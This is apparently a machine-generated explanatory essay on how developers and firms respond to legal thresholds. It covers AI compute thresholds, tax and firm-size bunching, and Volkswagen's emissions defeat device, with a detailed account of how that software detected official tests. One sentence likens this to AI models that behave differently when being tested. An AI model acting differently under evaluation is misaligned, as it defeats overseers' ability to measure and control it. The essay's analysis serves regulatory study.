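# How developers respond to compute, capability and sentience thresholds in AI law

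## Threshold rules and the ways of staying below them

A threshold rule imposes legal duties when a measured quantity passes a fixed value. For example, a business must register for value-added tax when its turnover passes a set figure, and an employer comes under extra labour law when its staff passes a set number. A growing part of AI law uses such rules. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 place special duties on developers who train models with more than a stated amount of computation. Other rules depend on a company's revenue or a model's test scores, and some proposals would tie duties to signs of sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

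Any legal threshold gives developers a reason to stay below it. Some make the product smaller or safer, which may be what the legislature wanted. Others leave the product unchanged and lower the number that counts toward the threshold. Sometimes no one reacts to the threshold, but technology changes until the threshold no longer separates dangerous products from harmless ones.

### Why lawmakers draw lines

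The obvious alternative to a threshold is a general standard, such as a duty to test any AI model that could cause serious harm. Somebody must then decide, model by model, who owes the duty, and the developer may learn the answer late. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the fullest defence of thresholds for AI, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that an easily measured quantity gives developers legal certainty and saves both sides money, because regulators can ignore the large majority of models that fall below the threshold. A high enough threshold also spares start-ups and university laboratories. Heim and Koessler cite older rules that also use thresholds. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union, and the US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological assessment by checking whether a contaminant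 has passed a set concentration, and investigates further only if it has.

Threshold rules are somewhat arbitrary, since two nearly identical firms on either side of the line owe different duties. Economists call a threshold a notch when the total cost jumps there, and tax records show how people respond to notches.

A deeper difficulty is that threshold rules usually measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for what lawmakers want to control. User numbers stand in for a platform's influence on society, and computation for dangerous capability. A sentience threshold would have to rely on observable behaviour or design, because nobody can measure sentience directly. According to Heim and Koessler, the quantities that are easiest to measure tend to track risk least well. They propose matching the duty to the proxy, so that a crude proxy triggers light, reversible duties, such as notifying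 a regulator, while more burdensome duties wait for better evidence.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is a total and not a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

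C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text the model trains on). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, as Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Passing a token forward through the network takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more. The estimate leaves out computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, which is minor in large models.

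Training compute can be estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Two models from 2024, both long since overtaken, serve as examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, matching Meta's own figure. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

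Counting only active parameters can change which side of the EU's threshold a model falls on. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, follows the standard practice of counting only the active ones, since the others perform no operations on that token. Using all 671 billion in the formula would give about 6 × 10^25, eighteen times as much, and put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) offers the formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. It also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. Either estimate should be accurate to within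 30 per cent.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Lawmakers chose training compute mainly because it can be measured, developers know it before release, and it correlates with capability. The evidence for this correlation begins with Kaplan and colleagues, who trained many language models of different sizes and measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token of text. Loss fell smoothly as compute rose over more than seven orders of magnitude. Their exponent of 0.050 means that ten times as much compute, used efficiently, lowers loss by only about 11 per cent.

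Heim and Koessler say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that none of these correlations is tight. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of the GPT-3 family, whose early models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic before performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator who knew only the compute could not have predicted when the jump would happen.

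Heim and Koessler nonetheless find six advantages in using compute. Among them, it tracks risk to some extent, is cheap to measure, and can be estimated before training starts, because developers plan expensive runs carefully. Outsiders such as cloud providers could check it without seeing a company's secrets. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold affects rich companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

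Compute thresholds are hard to circumvent. A developer might get a low score on a dangerous-capability test without making the model much weaker, but training with less compute, using the same design and methods, produces a worse model. If that is right, compute is an unusually robust proxy for capability, because the easiest way to reduce compute also reduces capability. This argument depends entirely on the design and methods staying the same.

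Heim and Koessler recommend compute only as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention and require the developer to study its risks. The results of that study, especially of capability tests, should then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) sorts researchers into three groups: those who favour compute thresholds if lawmakers implement them well, those who would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and those who would use them only alongside measures closer to the risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts compute as a useful pre-screen but argues that it does nothing to govern a model after training. Since Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy", the disagreement is mostly about how quickly it will become less reliable and how much weight legislators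 should give it in the meantime.

### Regulatory arbitrage

In a 2010 article, *Regulatory Arbitrage*, the law professor Victor Fleischer gave the standard account of how people get round rules. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, reports that he defines regulatory arbitrage as manipulating the structure of a deal to exploit a gap between its economic substance and its regulatory treatment. Fleischer's example is a company that would be better governed under Delaware corporate law but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, without changing its business. This is rational as long as the company saves more than the new structure costs, so arbitrage should increase as rules become more burdensome and decrease as restructuring becomes more expensive.

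Fleischer lists five constraints on regulatory arbitrage: legal constraints, such as anti-avoidance clauses and tests of economic substance; transaction costs; the lawyers' professional reputation; ethics; and the political goodwill a company needs from government. He thought the professional and ethical constraints were almost trivial in practice. In the abstract, which TaxProf Blog (2010) reprinted, he adds that arbitrage shifts the cost of regulation from the well-advised to everyone else.

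The incentive for ordinary financial arbitrage wears off as more people exploit it, because traders buy the cheap asset and sell the expensive one until the prices meet. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that regulatory arbitrage has no such end point. Suppose capital rules add 1 per cent to a bank's cost of holding a $100 share, but only half a per cent for an equivalent derivative. The same economic position then costs $101 as a share and $100.50 as a derivative, and the gap remains until the rule changes, however much people trade.

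Partnoy also wants scholars to stop calling the practice "perfectly legal" and to consider whether the people involved reasonably believed they deserved the lighter treatment. Lawyers usually distinguish avoidance, which means staying below a line by lawful choices, from evasion, which means breaking the law, for example by false reporting. Real conduct often falls between the two. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, complains that "regulatory arbitrage" has become a name for every sort of legal avoidance, and that this loose usage encourages the fatalistic view that all regulation is futile. The term is better kept for changing the form, measured features or location of an activity to escape a rule while keeping its substance, because a company that gives up the substance has complied with the rule.

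Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Macroresilience's *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Efficiency-Resilience Tradeoff* (2009), a blog post on banking, treats regulatory arbitrage as a consequence of Goodhart's law in financial regulation.

Researchers established the link between compute and capability when no developer had a legal reason to keep compute low. Heim and Koessler could reply that the link is causal, not merely statistical, so it should hold better than most such links once developers have that reason. This reply is fair if a developer's methods are fixed, but weaker if the developer can fund research into getting more capability from the same compute.

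### Five ways to end up below a line

The simplest way to stay below a threshold is to reduce whatever the rule regulates. If a household pays a higher rate for electricity above a certain monthly use, it can fit efficient bulbs to stay under that level. Pollman notes scholarship that credits penalties with encouraging efficient bulbs and cars. A developer can likewise train a smaller, weaker model, though society then loses whatever good the stronger model would have done.

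Developers can also stay below a threshold by shifting resources to something nobody measures, just as an airline passenger can move heavy books from her suitcase to her coat pockets without reducing the plane's load. In AI, the most likely place to shift them is inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to produce answers.

Where the rule depends on categories, people can reclassify or split the activity. For example, an office worker who needs a signature for any purchase above £500 can order £900 of equipment on two forms. Whole businesses depend on reclassification. Pollman describes how Uber avoided the costs of employment law by treating its drivers as something other than employees. A similar tactic is to move the activity to another country. Facebook changed its terms so that its American headquarters, under looser privacy law, handled the data of 1.5 billion users whom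 its Irish office had previously served.

Some people stay below a threshold by falsifying the measurement without changing what it measures, as when the driver of a leased car with a mileage cap winds back the odometer. Modern methods can be subtler, because software can recognise an inspector. Uber's Greyball tool identified officials who were posing as customers to gather evidence against the company, showed them a fake version of the app and blocked their bookings. London's transport authority cited the tool when it refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017.

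A compute threshold can become obsolete without anyone trying to evade it, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that these improvements had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model three years later with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Heim and Koessler class this as natural progress, not circumvention. They also note an opposite effect, in which computation gets cheaper and a fixed threshold begins to cover the small actors it was meant to spare.

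The two models of 2024 show how quickly this can happen. DeepSeek-V3 appeared five months after Meta's model and used less than a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek reports scores of 75.9 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 59.1 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Meta reports 73.3 and 51.1. Test conditions may have differed somewhat, and DeepSeek also trained its model on material from another of its models, a technique called distillation, which the compute estimate does not fully count. Still, DeepSeek's model scored higher and falls below the EU's compute threshold, while Meta's exceeds it.

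### Three questions to ask of each case

The same number can come about in all these ways, so we can conclude little from it alone. It helps to ask whether the actor intended to stay below the threshold, whether the underlying harm or capability fell, and whether the measurement was accurate.

| Way of ending up below the line | Intended? | Did the harm or capability fall? | Was the measurement true? |
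|---|---|---|---|
| Real reduction | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Shift to an unmeasured dimension | Usually | Little or not at all | Yes, but incomplete |
| Reclassifying or splitting | Usually | No | Yes, under the chosen label |
| Falsified measurement | Yes | No | No |
| Obsolescence | No | No, it rises below the line | Yes |

Intention is the hardest to establish from outside. DeepSeek presents its low training cost as an engineering goal, and a compute count below 10^25 is no evidence that European law influenced it. With thousands of taxpayers or firms, economists can look for bunching, which means more cases just below a threshold than they would expect without it. Only a few companies train the largest models, so that method has little data to use, and researchers must rely more on internal documents or the timing of design changes.

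Determining whether the harm or capability fell requires evidence separate from the proxy, such as pollution measured on the road or a model's performance in actual use. Whether it fell matters more for policy than intention does, because a rule succeeds or fails by whether the response to it reduces the danger, whatever the motive.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it surveys rely on compute figures reported by developers, and that none has an independent technical means of verifying them. Outsiders can sometimes run a rough check. For example, DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for its main training run. Dividing the run's estimated compute by that time gives an average of about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, which an engineer can compare with the chip's specification. This check is not fully independent, because it relies on DeepSeek's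 own chip-hour figure.

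## Tax and firm-size thresholds

Tax and employment law have used thresholds for decades, and millions of people and firms have filed records that place them near one. Economists use these records to estimate how many people and firms respond to a threshold and how strongly. With a second source of data, economists can sometimes also tell whether people and firms changed what they did or only what they reported.

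### Notches and kinks

A simple model shows how strong the incentive to stay below a threshold can be. Suppose that a firm chooses its size x and earns a yearly profit of

profit = s·x − x²/2

Here s is the firm's natural size, the size it would choose if no law interfered. Profit peaks at x = s, where it equals s²/2. A firm that is d units below its natural size loses d²/2 in profit, so small reductions cost very little. Shrinking from 101 to 100 costs half a unit of profit, while shrinking from 110 to 100 costs 50.

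Now suppose that a law imposes a fixed cost F on every firm larger than T. This is a notch, because the whole cost arrives at once. A firm whose natural size is above T can keep that size and pay F, or shrink to T and lose (s − T)²/2. It does better to shrink if that loss is smaller than F, so it stays at T whenever s lies between

T and T + √(2F)

Suppose the threshold T is 100 and the fixed cost F of exceeding it is 50. Every firm with a natural size from 100 to 110 then limits itself to 100, so no firm operates between 100 and 110. Firms with a natural size above 110 pay the 50 and do not shrink, because the cost is the same however far they exceed the threshold.

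A cost of F = 50 is only 1 per cent of the 5,000 that a firm of size 100 earns, yet it leads some firms to give up nearly a tenth of their size. If the legislature cuts F by three quarters, to 12.5, the range of sizes at which firms hold back shrinks only by half, from ten units to five.

At a kink, the cost grows gradually from zero. Suppose a firm instead pays 2 for each unit of size above 100. It then stops growing when another unit would add less than 2 to its profit before the charge, at x = s − 2. Only firms with a natural size from 100 to 102 end up at exactly 100, and all larger firms end up two units below their natural size.

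| Natural size | Size chosen at a notch (fixed cost of 50 above 100) | Size chosen at a kink (charge of 2 per unit above 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 101 | 100 | 100 |
| 106 | 100 | 104 |
| 109 | 100 | 107 |
| 112 | 112 | 110 |
| 127 | 127 | 125 |

The firm in the last row pays 50 under either rule. A kink can therefore place the same burden on a large firm while giving firms near the threshold much less reason to stop there.

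In this model, a firm has to shrink to avoid the cost. Real firms may have a cheaper option, such as reporting a size of 100 while operating at 106. Official records would look the same whether a firm shrank or underreported its size.

### How economists measure bunching

To measure bunching, economists sort firms or taxpayers into narrow bins by size or income and count how many fall in each. They set aside the bins around the threshold and fit a smooth curve through the rest. The curve estimates how many each bin would hold without the threshold. Economists then compare the real counts with the curve to measure the excess below the threshold and the gap above it.

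Suppose the model normally has eight firms for each unit of size. The notch then produces 80 extra firms at 100 and leaves no firms between 100 and 110. An economist who saw only the counts could calculate the cost of the duty from this bunching, even though that cost appears in nobody's accounts. At eight firms per unit, the 80 extra firms must have come from a range ten units wide, so the duty must cost 10²/2, or 50.

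Frictions can make this estimate far too low. If half the firms do not know about the threshold or cannot adjust their size, only 40 extra firms appear at 100. The economist would infer a range of five units and a cost of 12.5, a quarter of the true figure. But the firms that did not respond remain in the gap, leaving it half full instead of empty. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) developed a method that uses the cases left in the gap to estimate how many people were held back by frictions, and scales up the bunching accordingly.

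The method needs many accurately measured cases. If recorded sizes are off by a few units, the spike spreads into neighboring sizes, and if another rule starts at a nearby size, its effects mix with those of the rule being studied. With few cases, a gap may be due to chance. If an economist expects three cases in a range and they occur independently, the range will be empty about one time in twenty even if nobody is avoiding it.

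### Income tax in Pakistan

Pakistan's income tax in the late 2000s had many notches, because each bracket's rate applied to a person's whole income, not just the part above the bracket's threshold. For the self-employed, the rate rose from zero to 25 per cent in thirteen steps. At 300,000 rupees it rose by 2.5 percentage points, so earning one rupee above that amount added about 7,500 rupees to a person's tax.

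Just above a threshold where the tax bill jumps, people could take home more money by earning less. Kleven and Waseem call this range of incomes strictly dominated, because earning exactly the threshold amount would be better for anyone, however much or little they like to work. Anyone still in the range must have been unaware of the jump or unable to adjust their income, which makes the range useful for measuring these frictions.

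Kleven and Waseem had every personal income tax return filed for 2006 to 2008, about a million a year. They found sharp bunching among the self-employed below the notches, and more of it where the tax rate rose more. Some of the apparent bunching was only rounding, because almost 60 per cent of the self-employed reported their income in whole thousands of rupees and the tax thresholds were round numbers too. They therefore separately analysed people who did not round. For the full population, they compared the thresholds with similar round numbers where the tax rate did not change.

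Even with such strong incentives, between 50 and 80 per cent of the self-employed in the dominated ranges and about 90 per cent of the wage earners did not respond. Kleven and Waseem calculate that without frictions, bunching would have been two to five times as large among the self-employed and ten times as large among wage earners. People who had filed returns before were less likely to be in a dominated range, which suggests that bunching grows as people learn the rules. A weak response soon after a threshold takes effect may therefore be a poor guide to the response some years later.

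The taxpayers were not very sensitive to tax in general. Kleven and Waseem estimate that the self-employed would raise their income by only about 1 to 3 per cent if they could keep 10 per cent more of each additional rupee. The published version of the study, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013), concludes that notches are inefficient because they cause large responses even among people who would react only modestly to an ordinary tax.

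A 2008 reform allowed a direct comparison between notches and kinks. Wage earners could now choose between the old kind of schedule and one in which the tax rose gradually. This choice in effect replaced each notch with kinks at higher incomes. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, and Kleven and Waseem found that any bunching at the new kinks was too small to distinguish from chance.

Pakistan also had a threshold for classifying taxpayers as self-employed or wage earners. People who got more than half their income from self-employment paid the higher self-employed rates on all their income, while everyone else paid the lower wage-earner rates. Unusually many taxpayers reported a self-employment share just below half. They could have done this without changing their total income, by moving some of it from self-employment to wages.

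To separate real changes from false reports, researchers need a second measurement or an unusual tax rule. For wage earners, Kleven and Waseem compared taxable income with the wages that employers had reported, which an employee cannot easily falsify. They concluded that about two thirds of the response was real. Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2015), in *Production versus Revenue Efficiency with Limited Tax Capacity*, used a rule under which Pakistani companies pay tax on either profits or turnover, whichever bill is higher. Inventing costs lowers a company's tax on profits but not its tax on turnover. Switching from one tax to the other therefore greatly changes a company's incentive to cheat but has little effect on its incentive to produce, so bunching at the switching point mostly reflects evasion. Best and colleagues estimate that taxing turnover reduces evasion by up to 60 to 70 per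 cent of corporate income.

### VAT registration in the United Kingdom

A British business must register for value-added tax once its taxable turnover passes a threshold, which rose from £58,000 in 2004/05 to £81,000 in 2014/15. A registered business charges VAT on its sales and reclaims the VAT it has paid on its purchases. For some firms the threshold is a large notch. If a hairdresser who takes £81,000 a year from the public registers and cannot raise her prices, VAT at 20 per cent takes a sixth of her receipts, or £13,500, less the VAT she can reclaim on shampoo and equipment.

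In *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, Liu, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) linked VAT and corporation tax records for 968,353 companies over eleven years, giving about 3.5 million yearly observations. They sorted companies into bins £1,000 wide and fitted the expected curve using only the bins more than £14,000 below the threshold or more than £24,000 above it. The excess below the threshold was 1.36 times the number of companies expected in an average bin (standard error 0.20), or about as many companies as would normally fall in a band of turnover £1,360 wide.

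This average covers firms in very different situations. On average, 43 per cent of the companies below the threshold had registered voluntarily, and about half of those voluntarily registered in 2004/05 still were three years later. The reason is that a firm gains from registering if its customers are themselves registered businesses. It can then reclaim VAT on its own purchases, and the VAT it adds to its bills costs its customers nothing because they can reclaim it, unlike the hairdresser's customers.

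Liu and colleagues therefore predicted that bunching would be concentrated among firms that sell mostly to the public, buy few inputs and face strong competition. To test this, they separated firms that were likely to register voluntarily from the rest. Among the rest, the bunching estimate rose from 0.5 for the quarter of firms in industries that sell least to consumers to about 1.4 for the quarter in industries that sell most. Among firms likely to register voluntarily, it stayed between 0.3 and 0.6, with no clear pattern. The results for competition also fitted the prediction, and those for inputs mostly did. The incentive to stay below the threshold therefore ranges from strong to nonexistent, depending on the firm.

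The true response is probably larger than the estimate. The threshold applies to taxable turnover, which leaves out exports and exempt goods, but Liu and colleagues had to use the slightly different turnover figure in corporation tax records, and the mismatch blurs the spike. They found some signs of under-reporting, but could not tell how much of the bunching came from it and how much from firms limiting their sales. A plumber who stops taking jobs in March and a plumber who takes cash and hides it both report turnover just below the threshold.

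### French firms with 49 employees

French firms take on many new duties when they reach 50 employees. They must set up and fund a works council, an elected body that represents the staff. They also need a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, and large layoffs become more expensive. In French tax records, the number of firms spikes at 49 employees and drops sharply at 50.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used this pattern to estimate what the duties cost. It drew on tax records for about 2.2 million firms a year from 1995 to 2007 and based its main estimates on manufacturers in 2000. In most countries, firm sizes follow a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The paper found that the French line has a bulge just below 50 employees and a shallow valley up to about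 59, then continues parallel to its earlier path but lower.

Their estimate depends mostly on the lower line. In the model above, a fixed cost leaves large firms at their natural size, while a cost per unit makes all of them somewhat smaller. A lasting drop in the line therefore suggests a cost that grows with the number of workers. Garicano and colleagues estimate that this cost is equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. The jump in cost at the fiftieth worker was comparatively small, about a fifth of one worker's wage.

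From this they calculated that the duties cost France 3.4 per cent of GDP. This estimate assumes that French wages cannot fall far enough to absorb the cost, and it drops to 1.3 per cent if wages are fully flexible. It also leaves out any wider benefit to society, such as lower public health costs if safety committees prevent accidents.

The calculation assumes that firms with 49 employees in the tax records really have 49. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, checked this against social security records, in which employers must list every job with its dates and hours. Payroll software produces these records, and errors can lead to heavy fines. Askenazy and colleagues used them to recalculate each firm's headcount for 2002 to 2015, using the tax form's definition. The spike at 49 and the lasting drop above it both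 disappeared.

Many firms get their headcount slightly wrong for innocent reasons, so Askenazy and colleagues looked at how the errors changed near the threshold. About half of all firms reported fewer employees than were in the rebuilt count, and this share rose to about 70 per cent at 50 employees. The size of the errors is stronger evidence that some were deliberate. The share of firms understating by exactly one employee jumped at 50 employees, the share understating by two jumped at 51, the share understating by three jumped at 52, and so on. Each of these errors brings the declared number to 49. The pattern continued for some firms more than 20 employees above the threshold.

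Random errors in the rebuilt counts do not seem to explain why they differ from the tax records. Such errors would spread out a genuine spike at 49 in both directions, so firms with a rebuilt count of 48 would often seem to have overstated their size by one in the tax records. Askenazy and colleagues found no such pattern.

Firms also ran little risk of being caught misreporting. The number of employees on the tax form generally does not affect a firm's tax, so tax inspectors have little reason to check it. Labour inspectors use a different, legal definition of size, based on full-time equivalents over many months, which is too complicated for outsiders to calculate. In practice, employees and unions rely on the declared number, which is often public, and this protects firms that under-report. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) found in *Do French companies under-report their workforce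 at 49 employees* that the share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent at a declared size of 50, but hardly changed at an actual size of 50.

Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and thought it unlikely to matter, given the threat of fines and prison. They also pointed out that investment per worker rises just below the threshold, as it would if firms were buying machines to avoid hiring. This evidence is weaker if the number of workers is the declared one, because a firm that has 52 employees and declares 49 will appear to invest 6 per cent more per worker without investing any more.

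The staircase of errors is very hard to explain except by deliberate under-reporting, so most of the spike at 49 probably comes from false declarations. The economic cost of the duties is less certain. Garicano and colleagues report similar estimates from social security data, because their method depends more on the lower line than on the spike. But Askenazy and colleagues compared firms with 50 to 55 actual employees and found that those declaring fewer than 50 grew about as fast afterwards as those declaring 50 or more. If many firms neither shrink nor comply, the duties cost the economy less than 3.4 per cent of GDP, but they also protect fewer workers than intended.

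Under France's 2019 PACTE law, some duties, including profit-sharing, begin only after a firm has exceeded the threshold for five years in a row, so a temporary rise in staff no longer triggers them. As a more direct remedy, Askenazy and colleagues suggest that the authorities check firms' sizes using the social security data they already hold.

### Splitting a business

An owner can also stay below a threshold by dividing the business, without shrinking it or lying about its size. A company that wants 50 employees can become two companies with 25 each. Garicano and colleagues note that each company then needs separate accounts, the owner must show that the two operate independently, and both become harder to control. In terms of the model, splitting is worthwhile if these costs are lower than F.

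Garicano and colleagues tested whether splitting explained the French spike by looking separately at independent firms and at subsidiaries of larger groups. The break at 50 appeared in both, so splitting cannot be the main cause. They also did not find an unusual number of new firms with 45 to 49 employees, which they would expect if owners were dividing companies at that size. But the break was weaker when they added up all the subsidiaries of each group, so some groups may have arranged their subsidiaries to stay below the threshold.

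Lawmakers can respond by counting connected firms together. In France, according to Garicano and colleagues, a few of the duties apply to the whole group, mainly because of court decisions. In Britain, the Value Added Tax Act 1994 lets the tax authority treat people who have artificially separated parts of one business as a single taxable person. To decide whether the separation is artificial, the authority considers how closely the people are linked financially, economically and organisationally. For example, if a couple run a pub in which he sells the drinks and she sells the food as a separate business, the authority can add their turnovers together.

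Such a test is hard to plan around, but an official must investigate each case, and honest owners of related businesses cannot always predict the outcome. A fixed ownership test is quicker to apply and easier to predict, but it creates another threshold that owners can plan around. If the law combines companies only when the same person owns more than half of each, an owner can avoid the rule by keeping exactly half of the second company and giving the rest to a relative.

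## Emissions and fuel-economy tests

Car regulators use a physical measurement, whereas tax offices and labour inspectors rely mostly on figures that firms report about themselves. Before a new model goes on sale, a test car drives on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments analyse its exhaust. The fixed schedule makes results comparable between cars, but it also means that engineers know in advance how the car will be driven during the twenty minutes or so that are measured.

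### Volkswagen's defeat device

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Cars can remove most of these gases, but the equipment burns extra fuel, clogs filters or uses up a fluid that needs refilling. A carmaker therefore saves money and trouble if the equipment works fully only during laboratory tests. US law bans components that do this, which it calls defeat devices.

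Volkswagen's defeat device was software in the engine computer. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out from the code how it recognised a test. The software tracked distance travelled against time since the engine started. Because an official test fixes the speed second by second, every car under test produces almost the same curve. Volkswagen's engineers stored upper and lower limits around the curves for several official tests. While the car stayed within a test's limits, the emission controls ran fully. Once it left them, as it soon would on an ordinary journey, the software switched to a second set of instructions that weakened the controls. Engineers later added a check for steering-wheel movement, since the wheel isn't turned when a car is tested on rollers.

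Contag and colleagues tested about 900 versions of engine software and found a possible defeat device in more than 400 of them. They also found a cruder device in a Fiat Chrysler car that cut back the emission controls 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. The European laboratory test of the time lasted just under 20 minutes. AI regulators face a similar problem with models that behave differently when they are being tested.

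Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the Volkswagen device without seeing any code. Working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, they put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on public roads. Two Volkswagens that had passed laboratory tests emitted between 5 and 35 times the legal limit on the road. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel could meet the American standard in ordinary driving.

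The researchers published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled its cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested the updated cars in 2015 and found that they still emitted too much. The state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then refused to approve the next year's models until Volkswagen explained the excess emissions. In September 2015, the company admitted what it had done, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

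The cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road as the standard allowed, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The limit was 0.07 grams per mile, so the highest emissions were nearly 3 grams per mile. Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015) reported that the first accusation covered about 482,000 American cars from the 2009 to 2015 model years. Cars with larger engines later brought the American total to about 590,000, and Volkswagen said that some 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. In 2016 the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly on buying back or repairing cars. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felonies and accepted criminal and civil penalties of $4.3 billion.

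Volkswagen clearly intended to cheat the test, since code that compares a journey with the official test schedule has no other plausible use. The cars' emissions on the road did not fall to the level the law required. The laboratory's instruments accurately measured the exhaust, but during the test the car was running in a way its owner would almost never experience.

Other carmakers' diesels also polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and most of those companies escaped comparable penalties. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to a University of Michigan account, about 90 per cent exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard. The carmakers did not deny that the emission controls switched off, but argued that this was legal because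 European rules, like American ones, let a car reduce its controls to protect the engine.

The two systems differed in who had to justify such an exemption. ICCT (2016) explains that American rules required a manufacturer to list every device that changes the emission controls, and to justify each one, when applying for approval. European rules had no comparable procedure, so a carmaker could decide that an exemption applied and wait for someone to object. The EU has since required manufacturers to declare such devices, and in 2020 its Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covers sudden damage to an engine and not ordinary wear. Until then, it was arguably lawful in Europe to use much the same engineering that clearly counted as evasion in the United States.

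### The gap between laboratory and road in Europe

The gap between official and on-road emissions has a longer history for carbon dioxide, and it has been mostly lawful. An engine's CO2 emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns, so drivers' own fuel records can serve as a second measurement. Researchers express the gap as the percentage by which on-road emissions exceed the official figure. A car with an official value of 100 grams per kilometre that emits 137 on the road has a gap of 37 per cent.

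Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, measured the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions using data from a German website where drivers log their mileage and fuel. For new cars, the gap grew from 4 per cent in 2001 to about 37 per cent in 2016. Estimates from other samples are a little higher. Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high* gives an earlier ICCT figure of 42 per cent.

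Carmakers could widen the gap between test and real-world fuel use without falsifying results. The old European test allowed any laboratory temperature from 20 to 30 degrees, and engines use less fuel when it is warm. Engineers could start with a full battery, so that the engine did not have to recharge it, and fit tyres that rolled easily. The rules also let a company declare a figure up to 4 per cent below the measured one. Engineers also worked on features that saved more fuel in the test than in everyday driving. A system that stops the engine at traffic lights saves a lot of fuel in a test in which the car is stationary for about a quarter of the time, but very little on a motorway.

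Some of the gap comes from ordinary driving rather than gaming, because people drive fast, carry luggage and use air conditioning. But driving habits are unlikely to have changed enough in fifteen years to explain a ninefold increase. Over the same period, carmakers had more and more to gain from a low figure. Several countries taxed cars by their official emissions, and in 2009 the EU set limits on the average CO2 of each manufacturer's new cars. LeRaffl (2026) explains in *Good on Paper* that the penalty is now €95 for every gram above the target, multiplied by the number of cars sold. A company that sells a million cars and exceeds its target by 5 grams owes €475 million.

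This penalty rises with each gram above the target (a kink) instead of jumping at the target (a notch), but that doesn't discourage companies from gaming the measurement. Any company above its target saves €95 per car for each gram it removes, whether it improves the engine or only the test result.

The cars did become somewhat cleaner, but their emissions on the road fell only about a third as much as their official emissions. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024), an earlier report in the same series, compared combustion and hybrid cars built in 2009 and 2022, converting the later official figures to the old test's scale. Average official emissions fell from 146 to 118 grams per kilometre, while emissions on the road fell from 172 to 162.

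Intent is harder to judge here than with Volkswagen, because nobody can tell a useful fuel-saving feature from one a company chose for its effect on the test. The harm fell, but by much less than the official figures suggested. The measurements were accurate for the conditions the rules prescribed, but those conditions had become less like ordinary driving.

### Who gains when firms game a rule

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, argue that buyers usually benefit overall when carmakers exaggerate fuel economy to meet a strict rule. In their model, the exaggeration misleads buyers, some of whom choose the wrong car, but it also costs carmakers less than real improvement, and competition passes part of that saving on to buyers through lower prices.

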